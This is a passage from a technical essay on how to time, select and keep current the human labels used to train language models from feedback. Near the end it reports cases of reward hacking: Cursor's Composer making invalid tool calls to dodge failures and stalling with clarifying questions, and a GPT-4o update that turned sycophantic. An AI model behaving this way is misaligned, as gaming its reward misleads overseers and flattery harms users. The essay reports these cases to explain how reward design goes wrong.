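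Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage, meaning more varied data, explained the advantage of fresh outputs, and did not find it a convincing explanation by itself. Offline training did improve when the data came from a source close to the starting policy. Labels on other models' answers are often a worse match. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared starting models' own answers with other models' answers on 2,000 prompts, and every starting model tested gave its own answers higher probability. A team that buys or downloads labels instead of collecting its own may therefore need a fresh batch sooner.

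### Learning new behaviour from old recordings

Offline labels can teach behaviour that is not in the recordings, provided the recordings contain its parts. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open area. A person compared short pieces of its paths and preferred anticlockwise movement. The algorithm joined pieces of different paths, and the robot learned to circle the area continuously, although the recordings contained no complete circle.

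In another test, the recordings showed a cart moving at random with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. After training on comparisons of these recordings, the policy kept the pole upright and in view for 111 steps. In a third test, six volunteers taught a robot to reach a goal in a maze. The best version of the method scored 122.6 when trained on their labels, compared with 134.6 when the algorithm received the true reward.

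These tasks were small, and the random recordings covered most of what the robots could do. Random text would not cover good reports in the same way. In the main experiments, Shin and colleagues also chose the comparisons in rounds, refitting the reward model as answers came in. As an intermediate option, a team that can't retrain its policy repeatedly can generate a large, varied pool of outputs once and use early answers to choose which outputs people label next.

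### How few rounds can suffice

Kim and colleagues also studied the number of rounds mathematically. They treated training as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among options and gets feedback only on the ones it tries. As in Zhu and colleagues' formula, the learner has to infer the weights on a list of known features from the labels.

Training on a large enough first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the target. Labels on the new policy's outputs then cover the distinctions that still matter, so a second batch of the same size is more informative than the first. Each round can reduce the remaining error by a constant factor, down to a limit set by the batch size. For example, if every round halves the error, 1/64 of it remains after six rounds.

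Let ε be the error that the team will accept in the weights, R the greatest possible distance between the starting weights and the right ones, and C a measure of how badly outputs can cover the target within that distance. This C depends on the features and is not the same as the ratio above, but it has the same role. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors,

offline labels needed in the worst case ≈ C / ε²

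batched labels needed ≈ ln(R/ε) rounds × the larger of C and R²/ε²

With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the offline formula gives 100,000 labels, while the batched formula gives about four rounds of 1,600, or 6,400 in total. The batched total is lower because poor coverage raises the number of labels needed mainly at the start, rather than throughout collection as it does offline. The omitted factors could change these figures greatly, so the figures illustrate the pattern but are not a basis for a budget.

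Two rounds are enough if the team designs part of the data. Half the outputs in each round come from the current policy, and the other half come from a fixed set that tests all the features as evenly as possible. The team can prepare the fixed set before training. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, the theory also favors uneven batches. The first batch is large because coverage is poor at the start, the middle ones are smaller, and the last is large for precision.

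Language model training breaks this theory's assumptions, as it does those of Zhu and colleagues' formula, because the features are neither known nor fixed and raters may share biases. Designing the set also requires a calculation over every possible prompt and answer. The theory supports trying a few large batches before building an online system, but it doesn't show whether a team needs two batches or ten.

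### A timetable

Suppose a team wants 60,000 labels that take one minute each, or 1,000 hours of work. Its 50 raters each work 20 hours a week, so they can finish in one week. Retraining the policy and generating new outputs takes three days.

With offline collection, the team has a trained policy after 10 days, seven for labelling and three for training. With six batches of 10,000, labelling still takes seven days in total, but the six rounds of retraining take 18 days, which brings the total to 25.

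| Batches | Days to final policy, one-minute labels | Days to final policy, 30-minute labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 213 |
| 2 | 13 | 216 |
| 3 | 16 | 219 |
| 6 | 25 | 228 |

Collecting labels in six batches instead of one makes the first project two and a half times as long but lengthens the second by only 7%. Extra rounds therefore lengthen a project proportionally least when labels are slow to make. Labelling an outdated policy's outputs also wastes the most human time in those projects.

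In the 25-day schedule, raters have nothing to do for 18 days. The team could ask them to label more of the previous policy's outputs while the next one trains. Each batch would then be ready as soon as the previous round of training ended, and the project would take about 19 days. But every batch after the first would come from a policy one version older than in the 25-day schedule. Raters may also not be available in such short bursts, since labelling companies often deliver weekly.

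### Deciding on a schedule

A team can decide when to collect labels by testing how well its first labels generalize to the trained policy's outputs. It first spends perhaps a third of its label budget on an offline batch, trains a policy to the divergence it intends to use, and then collects about 1,000 comparisons of that policy's outputs. For long reports, the budget may cover only a few hundred. Two people should judge each pair independently.

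The team then checks how often the reward model agrees with the raters on the new outputs and on held-out outputs from the starting model. Its accuracy can be lower on the new outputs even if it isn't out of date, because a better policy produces more near-ties, which people also find hard to judge. If the raters' agreement with each other falls by about as much, the pairs have probably just become closer, but if the reward model's accuracy falls much further, it is failing on the new outputs.

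If the reward model remains accurate and people prefer the trained policy to the starting one, the team can collect the remaining labels in one parallel batch. This is likely for a change of tone or style, where the starting model already produces good examples fairly often. The team should still label samples from the newest policy if it is ready, since that adds no extra round.

If the reward model fails on the new outputs, the team should divide the remaining labels into two or three batches, then retrain and repeat the test after each. It should stop adding rounds when people no longer prefer the new policy to the previous one. The delay may outweigh a small improvement when each label takes one minute, but it rarely will when each takes 30 minutes.

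If the first batch contains no good outputs, comparing more outputs like these won't produce any. The team should first have people write some examples and train the model to imitate them, then collect comparisons of the trained model's outputs.

Fully online collection makes sense when each judgement takes only seconds and behaviour changes too quickly for batches, as it does for an agent that starts out acting at random. The team also needs to check the quality of labels before training on them. If checking a rater's work takes days, the team should use batches.

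## Selecting which outputs to have labelled

A team can reduce the number of labels it needs through active querying, which means asking raters to compare only the outputs likely to improve the reward model most. In the best simulated result so far, a method that included active querying matched ordinary offline training with a tenth of the labels. In other experiments, choosing outputs at random worked as well or better, so a team should test active querying on its own task before relying on it.

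### How active querying works

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. A rater's choice between two of its answers, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", would reveal almost nothing about which answers are right, whereas a choice between two others, "positive" and "Neutral.", would be informative.

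Software can look for useful questions as follows.

1. The policy generates many more outputs than anyone will label.
2. Several reward models, together called an ensemble, predict which output in each pair a rater would prefer. They learn from much the same labels but start from different random settings or train on different random samples.
3. The software picks the pair on which the predictions vary most.
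4. A rater compares the two outputs.
5. The team updates every reward model with the answer and repeats the process.

Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they showed to raters, and used disagreement among three reward models to choose which pairs to show. The method relies on the models' predictions agreeing where the existing labels already determine the answer and differing where they don't.

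Suppose three reward models estimate the probability that a rater will prefer output A to output B in two candidate pairs.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 52% | 51% | 47% | 50% | 0.0007 |
| Pair 2 | 85% | 55% | 10% | 50% | 0.1425 |

The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. For pair 1, all three models predict a near-tie, so the rater's answer will be close to random and training on it will improve the models little. For pair 2, the models' predictions differ widely and the variance is about 200 times as large, so the software sends pair 2 to a rater.

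Suppose the rater chooses A for pair 2. If the three models started with equal weight, each model's weight is now proportional to the probability it gave to A. Model 1's weight rises from 33% to 57%, model 3's falls to 7%, and the weighted prediction for pair 2 moves from 50% to 69%. The same answer on pair 1 would have moved that pair's prediction only to 50.1%. In practice, teams retrain the models instead of reweighting them, but the effect is similar.

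Because the software compares probabilities, it can distinguish real disagreement between reward models from a near-tie. Shin and colleagues instead counted how many models favoured each clip and scored a pair as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction favouring the first clip. With a small ensemble, this vote count can't make that distinction. Both pairs in the table split the models two to one, so both would score 2/9.

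The models can also agree and all be wrong. If every model has learned to reward copied sentences, for example, they will all confidently rate the copy higher, and the software will never request a label for it.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested active querying on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that had been trained by imitation but not from human feedback. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt, and collected the labels in batches of 64. They compared four schedules.

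- **Offline:** All the labels were on the starting model's responses, and the team kept the best saved version of the trained policy.
- **Periodic:** This was batched collection in about eight rounds of 25,600 labels. After each round, the team trained a new reward model and policy from the original starting point on all the labels so far.
- **Online:** The team adjusted the existing reward model and policy slightly after every batch. The policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulated rater compared two of them chosen at random.
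- **Information-directed exploration:** This was the online schedule with active querying. An ensemble chose which two of the sixteen responses to compare.

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and each of the 100 ensemble members predicted the winner of every pair. Training 100 separate large models would have taken too much compute, so the members shared one language model and differed only in small networks on top of it, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member combined a network trained on the labels with a random one that never changed, which helped keep the members' predictions different where there were few labels.

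Online training also needed a change to stop it from collapsing. With earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. In this kind of training, a signal determines whether the policy becomes more or less likely to write a response Y that the reward model has compared with another response Y′:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

Without the small positive number ε, the two responses get equal and opposite signals, such as +0.20 and −0.20. If ε were 0.01, the signals would be +0.21 and −0.19, so training would push one response up slightly more than it pushed the other down. This may help because making one response less likely must make others more likely, including bad ones that nobody has compared. Using a lower learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse also avoided the problem, but gave worse results.

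Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. At one minute per label, that would save about 3,000 hours of labelling. The periodic and online schedules also did much better than the offline one, partly because raters see outputs closer to those the policy currently produces. The tenfold saving therefore combines the effects of fresh outputs, continuous updates and active querying, and active querying alone would probably save less.

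The experiment replaced human raters with a reward model that had been fitted to real human feedback. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than Gemma. It chose between responses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its answers were noisy, but the simulation left out fatigue and the extra time people take over difficult comparisons. The same reward model also judged the final policies, so the results wouldn't show whether a policy had learned to exploit the reward model's flaws.

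### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They fitted this curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting model after n labels, and a and b are constants for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a. For larger n, each tenfold increase in labels cuts the loss rate by the same factor. With b = 0.2, for example, losses fall from 40% to 25%, then to 16%.

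If b is larger for active querying than for offline training, the saving grows with the number of labels, n, in proportion to n^(r − 1), where r is the b for active querying divided by the b for offline training. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that r is about 2.2. If r were actually 1.5, the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels would grow to about 70-fold at a million.

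The measurements stop at 200,000 labels. The projection extends the active curve to at least five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues derived doesn't rule out the projection, because their proof doesn't cover teams that use early labels to choose later comparisons. But the projection is a guess about how two curves continue, and it is too uncertain to base a budget on.

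### Which questions are worth asking

Several of the same researchers had reported a similar saving two years earlier. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, left the language model unchanged and used the labels only to improve a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses. They used an ensemble of ten members, batches of 32 questions and a simulated rater that gave the same answer twice only 62% of the time on average. Their best method matched the performance of ordinary sampling with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many.

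That method was double Thompson sampling, not the variance rule. It picks an ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest, then keeps picking members at random until one scores a different response highest. A rater compares the two responses. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels to find out which of two poor responses was worse. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that might be the best. The variance rule may have worked better in the 2026 experiment because the policy kept improving, so fewer of its sixteen responses were poor.

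In the 2024 experiment, performance appeared to level off under every method. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model. The thousandfold projection is based on a curve that has no such limit and keeps rising towards a 100% win rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether raters should compare outputs of similar or very different quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. A simple case shows when this is right. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the information that one comparison gives about the weight on a feature is

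p(1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first output. For a given difference, the information is greatest at p = 50%. A thorough report and a concise one that people like equally well make a useful pair, because the choice shows how much raters value thoroughness. Two nearly identical reports are also a near-tie, but the difference is close to zero, so the choice reveals almost nothing.

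Other evidence favours choosing pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 language models, tried several ways of choosing two for each prompt, and usually had another language model judge which was better. They used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on standard tests, in percentage points.

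| How they chose each pair | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain winner | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Pairs with a large predicted gap in quality between the two answers worked much better, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat training on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling often compared two strong answers, which gave DPO too little contrast to learn from.

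The last row suggests that these gains had little to do with learning what the judge preferred. Assuming that a large model's answer was better than a small one's, without collecting any judgements, gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A team that is paying people for labels probably wants a good reward model, and training on the most uncertain pairs produced one about as good as training on random pairs.

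### When random choice works as well

Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, choosing clips by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. They called their method a crude approximation and said a better one would estimate how much each answer would improve the final policy.

In their maze study, Shin and colleagues asked each of the six volunteers 100 randomly chosen questions. They then trained on 15 of each person's answers, picked either at random or by ensemble disagreement (active choice). Random choice scored 119.8 on average and active choice 117.3. When they pooled all 600 answers and again picked 15, random choice scored 122.5 and active choice 122.6. They suggest that active choice needs a large pool, because a small one contains few unusually informative questions.

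In one set of simulations, actively choosing which outputs to have labelled beat choosing them at random on 14 of 16 datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The result depended on how the policy was trained. With a different training algorithm, active choice scored 55 on one maze, compared with 87 for random choice. The number of initial labels also mattered. On a running task, the advantage of active choice was largest with 50 initial labels. With 25, the reward models were probably too poor to identify which outputs would be useful to label, and with 100, they were already good enough without active choice.

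A more recent test, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It selected the prompts to which a model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap in quality. This gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random choice. In one comparison, judged by the language model GPT-5-mini, the policy trained on randomly chosen pairs won 85% of the time, while the policy trained on selected pairs won 66%. The researchers suggest that fresh outputs from a capable model are already varied enough for a random sample to train it well.

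Actively choosing pairs did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on random pairs with two of the weaker judges, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general tests fell by 10 to 12 points. With actively chosen pairs, the average changed by less than half a point.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds of computing, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra three minutes are a serious delay when a model supplies the labels in seconds, but matter little if people need half an hour for each comparison. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, and it didn't use an ensemble, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Asghari and colleagues.

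### Optimistic exploration

Theorists have studied a different approach, called optimism. The learner assumes that each uncertain option is as good as the evidence allows, then tries the one that looks best. The trial either confirms that the option is good or corrects the learner's estimate. This works well when every trial returns a score. But a comparison reveals only the difference between two options, so the learner also has to choose a suitable second option to compare with the first.

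Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how an optimistic method can choose the wrong answers to compare. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the method doesn't try the good answer at first, it has no data on how the two bad answers compare with the good one, so it optimistically favours them both. It then keeps comparing the two bad answers, which gives it no information about how either compares with the good one.

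They prove that this can continue for a time that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If that ratio is 20, the policy has at least a 16% chance of remaining far from the best one for more than 200 million comparisons.

Some methods avoid this by comparing each new answer with one from the starting model. But once the policy is much better, labellers prefer its answer nearly every time, and the labels again carry little information. Li and Yan propose comparing the current policy's answers with those of the previous version, so that the answers it is compared against improve too. With almost no KL penalty, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T comparisons.

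The proof treats every answer as a separate option and leaves out prompts, and its guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. It therefore can't be used to predict how many labels a language model would need. It does suggest that a team that trains in rounds could run a cheap experiment by including some comparisons between the latest two policies.

### Choosing many questions at once

Active querying works best when each answer can influence the next question, but a project finishes sooner when many people answer at once. A team that selects 1,000 questions at once must do so before seeing any answers. The 1,000 questions that score highest for informativeness may include hundreds of versions of the same one, and after a few answers the team would learn almost nothing from the rest. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) concludes that the questions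 in a batch must differ from each other as well as be informative.

Small batches reduce the repetition but make people wait. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used batches of 64, so 20,000 labels require 313 consecutive rounds. The table compares the time needed to collect these labels with the time for 200,000 offline ones, assuming that updating the models and generating new responses takes five minutes per round and that raters are available around the clock.

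| Time per label | Offline, 64 raters | Offline, 640 raters | Active, 64 or more raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52 hours | 5 hours | 31 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1,563 hours | 156 hours | 183 hours |

With 64 raters, active querying is faster in both cases. With 640 raters, offline collection is faster, because only 64 people can work on an active batch at a time. Active querying also saves less money if the team pays raters while they wait. For one-minute labels, 64 raters would be idle for five minutes of every six, and the saving in paid hours would shrink from tenfold to 1.7-fold. For 30-minute labels, the saving would still be more than eightfold.

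Larger batches would shorten the wait if the team could keep them varied. The simplest way to do that is to take only one pair per prompt, as Asghari and colleagues did, and to limit the number of prompts on each subject. Another way is to shortlist the most informative questions and remove near-duplicates. *APReL* (2021), a software library for active querying, includes several methods for this. One groups similar questions from the shortlist and keeps a typical example from each group. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one.

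A third method, the determinantal point process, weighs information and variety together. For a batch of two questions, its score is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ measure how informative the questions are and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose question A has an information score of 1.0. Question B scores 0.9 but has a similarity of 0.95 to A, while question C scores 0.6 with a similarity of 0.1. A and B together score 0.08, and A and C score 0.36, so the method picks A and C. Larger batches use the determinant of a matrix of these values.

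A team can also shorten the wait. The small networks on top of the language model update quickly, so the team can refresh them every few minutes and retrain the whole policy less often. Raters can work through a queue of questions that an earlier version of the ensemble chose. Shin and colleagues point out that the search for a good question can stop at any time and return the best one found so far, so it can run while a rater answers the previous question.

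### Testing whether active querying pays

A team can test how much selection helps without any new human work by using labels it already has. The team hides the answers to a few thousand randomly chosen comparisons, then reveals them in the order the ensemble selects, training a reward model after every few hundred answers. It then repeats the process, revealing the answers in random order. The gap between the two learning curves shows the benefit of selection. As in the maze study, the test may underestimate this benefit if the pool is small.

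If the result is promising, the team can run a live trial. It selects half of the next batch actively and half at random, from the same prompts and policy, and mixes them so that raters can't tell which is which. It then trains one reward model on the earlier labels plus the active half, and another on the earlier labels plus the random half. Both models need testing on a separate random sample, because actively chosen questions would include too many difficult ones. The team should also train a policy against each reward model and have people compare the two policies' outputs.

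The trial should measure hours as well as labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative questions can be hard for people to answer, and may ask them to compare a very bad output with an irrelevant one. Active querying saves human time if

share of labels needed × (relative time per label + relative waiting time) < 1

with both times measured against a randomly chosen label. Suppose active querying needs 60% as many labels, and each takes 30% longer. Without waiting, the total is 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, a saving of 22%. If raters also wait for half the time that a random label takes, the total is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, and random choice is cheaper.

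Active querying is most likely to help when labels are slow to make, the candidate outputs vary widely and the preference is too complex to learn from a few hundred comparisons. Even then, the team should choose perhaps a fifth of the questions at random. Those labels can reveal mistakes that every member of the ensemble makes, which active querying misses because it selects questions on which the members disagree.

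## Keeping labels current while the model changes

A label is less useful if it arrives after the model has changed, even when the question was well chosen. Label latency is the time between a system producing an output and the label for that output reaching training. Most of that time is usually spent waiting, so a team can often get fresher labels without asking anyone to judge faster. But the reactions people can give soonest, such as a thumbs-up, don't always show whether an output was good.

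### Where the time goes

The times in this table are illustrative. In one project, hired raters compare short replies. In the other, experts compare long reports written by AI agents.

| Stage | Short replies | Expert reports |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the outputs | 1 minute | 5 hours |
| Waiting for a rater | 2 days | 14 days |
| Judging | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Checking the label's quality | 2 days | 5 days |
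| Waiting for the next retraining | 3 days | 3 days |
| **Label latency** | **7 days** | **22 days** |
| Retraining | 3 days | 3 days |
| Testing and deployment | 2 days | 2 days |

Judging takes less than half a percent of the latency in both projects. After the labels reach training, it takes another five days before users see a model trained on them.

By Little's law, the average wait for a rater is the number of items in the queue divided by the number that raters finish per day. Fifty raters who each work 20 hours a week finish 60,000 one-minute comparisons a week, so a queue of 10,000 means a wait of just over a day. If each comparison takes 30 minutes, the same queue means a wait of five weeks. A team can shorten the wait by deleting unanswered questions about old versions of the model, which wastes no rater time.

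How much latency matters depends on how quickly the policy is changing. A label becomes stale when the policy no longer produces outputs similar to the labeled ones, which can happen within an hour or take more than three weeks.

### Old labels and old outputs

Suppose that in March a rater preferred a short summary to a long one, and by June the policy writes only bulleted lists. The March label still accurately records the rater's preference, and a reward model can still learn from it, but the label gives little guidance about which of two bulleted lists is better.

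Updating the policy directly on old outputs causes a different problem, because it can push training in the wrong direction. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. For example, a policy might give either reply A, with a reward of 0.2, or reply B, with a reward of 0.6. It currently gives each half the time, but the training batch comes from an older version that gave A 90% of the time.

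| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total push from current outputs | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Total push from old outputs | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |

Training on the old outputs pushes the policy towards A, the worse reply, because A appears so often among them. Most algorithms subtract the average reward first. In this example they would then move the policy in the right direction, but only about a third as far as they should.

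The standard correction weights each old output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each A then counts 0.56 times and each B 5 times, which restores the correct totals. But the result depends heavily on the few examples of B, so an unlucky batch can distort it. Practical methods therefore limit or discard the largest weights, which brings back some of the bias.

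Researchers measure the age of such outputs by policy lag, the number of training updates between the version that produced an output and the version now being trained. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) averages the lag over all the tokens in an output, because a long answer may span several updates. If version 10 writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the second half, and training uses the answer at version 15, the lag is 5 for the first half and 3 for the second, so the average is 4. Of that average, 1 comes from updates made while the model was writing and 3 from updates made while the finished answer waited.

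Some lag is worth accepting because it saves time. In asynchronous training, some computers keep generating outputs while others update the policy, so updates don't have to wait for the slowest answer in each batch. A timing test by Li and colleagues found that this cut the time per update from 97 seconds to 26. But allowing a lag of up to eight updates slowed early learning, and average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems peaked at 36.3%, compared with 41.1% without asynchronous training. Discarding surplus answers that had waited too long, or that the policy had since become less likely to generate, raised the peak to 41.3% and kept most of the speed.

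Training can tolerate much more lag with a stronger correction. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjusted both the weight of each old output and the estimate of its quality. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy in mathematics at every lag they tried from 8 to 64 updates, and each update was about 1.7 times as fast as in ordinary training. On an information-search task, most of the other asynchronous methods they tested collapsed late in training.

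These results concern the age of outputs, not of human labels, so they don't show whether a reward model is still accurate after 64 updates. They apply more directly when a person's reaction is itself the reward, because the output can't be used for training until the person has reacted. At about four minutes each, 64 updates in the mathematics experiment took a little over four hours, much less than the wait for most paid labels.

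### Label annealing

Christiano and colleagues called their gradually falling labelling rate label annealing. After the initial labels on an untrained policy, the rate was roughly proportional to

T₀ / (T + T₀)

where T is the number of frames the agent has experienced. They set T₀ to 2 million for simulated robots and 5 million for Atari games. The rate drops to half its starting level when T = T₀, and to a third when T = 2T₀.

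If training lasts ten times as long as T₀, the first tenth of training gets 29% of these labels and the last tenth gets 4%. Out of 5,000 labels, that is about 1,450 and 200, compared with 500 each under a steady rate. This schedule suits an agent that starts out acting at random and changes fastest at the beginning. If a model's behaviour changes most near the end, a team should save more of its labels for that stage.

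The contractors' uneven pace disturbed this schedule. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and could start 10 to 30 minutes early or late. The agents kept training even when nobody was labelling, so they trained against an increasingly outdated reward model. A team can avoid this by pausing training when labels fall behind, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 were no longer used. Discarding labels wastes little work when each takes four seconds to make, but when each takes half an hour, it makes more sense to keep the old ones and give the new ones extra weight. Old labels also record which early mistakes were bad, and a reward model that no longer trains on them may fail to penalise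 those mistakes if they return.

### Buying labels by the week

The timing of paid labelling depends more on the vendor's schedule than on changes in the model. In the kind of six-week, $500,000 contract that Lambert describes, buyers spend the first weeks mainly refining the instructions, and they should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. They hope to see the data improving their model by week four or five.

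Buyers have to book labelers with scarce skills weeks ahead and often can't postpone a batch, so their training and testing software must be ready when the first batch arrives. Otherwise they can't find out what to change in the next batch, and they may have to keep paying for labels on outputs from a model they have little confidence in. Labels that don't fit into the buyer's existing software often go out of date before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into their final models.

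The faster the buyer updates the model, the fewer labels raters give to the old model's outputs. Suppose six equal batches arrive at the end of each week, and the team can switch raters to a new model only at the start of a week. If it takes ten days to check the first batch, retrain the model and make the new version available, raters will still be judging the starting model in week three, so half of the contract's labels, worth about $250,000, will be on its outputs. If the same work takes three days, the share falls to a third. It can therefore be worth rehearsing the whole process on a few hundred labels before the contract begins.

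Human-written example answers are easier to schedule than comparisons because they don't have to match what the current policy produces. A team can order them well in advance and save its time-critical labeling sessions for comparisons.

### Learning from users' reactions

A product with many users can get judgements much faster than a vendor can supply them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models directly on how programmers respond to their suggestions. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

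0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The real reward is more complicated. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, a Cursor model that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle works as follows.

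1. Users work with the current version, and software records their responses across billions of tokens.
2. The system converts the responses into rewards. For example, it can check whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make well-received behaviour more likely.
4. The team runs the new version on a set of coding tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
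5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the cycle begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so the model can learn from outputs from the current version or one very close to it. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the account gives no margins of error.

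The fast cycle also let Composer exploit its reward. At first, the system discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, so an invalid call, which the system discards, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

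Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking. Without a fix, its editing rate would have dropped sharply. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

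Longer tasks will slow this kind of feedback. Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for hours at a time. They thought feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, since users would be judging a finished result. By September 2026, Cursor had launched a product for work that lasts months and involves thousands of agents (Lindh, *Introducing Projects*). If users judged a three-month project only at the end, a model on a five-hour cycle could have been updated more than 400 times by then. Judging parts of the work along the way would give earlier feedback but bring the difficulties of splitting up a task.

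### When quick approval is misleading

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely to expose reward hacking than a benchmark is, because people trying to get work done notice when a model isn't helping. This is true only to the extent that the reward captures what users want. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that people liked in tests but turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

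According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, so they may have been only part of the cause.

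The new model did well on standard tests before the release, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions. The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' quick approval.

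OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

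Collecting labels faster would not have prevented this mistake, since the users' ratings were already fast. A team that trains on quick reactions also needs a slower check based on other evidence, such as expert review or whether the advice worked.

### Outcomes that take weeks

People often can't tell whether advice was good until they have acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to measure how users' opinions of chatbot conversations change. Soon after a conversation ends, the extension asks the user to rate it, then looks for a related event. For example, if someone asked for travel advice, a booking confirmation might prompt the extension to ask whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

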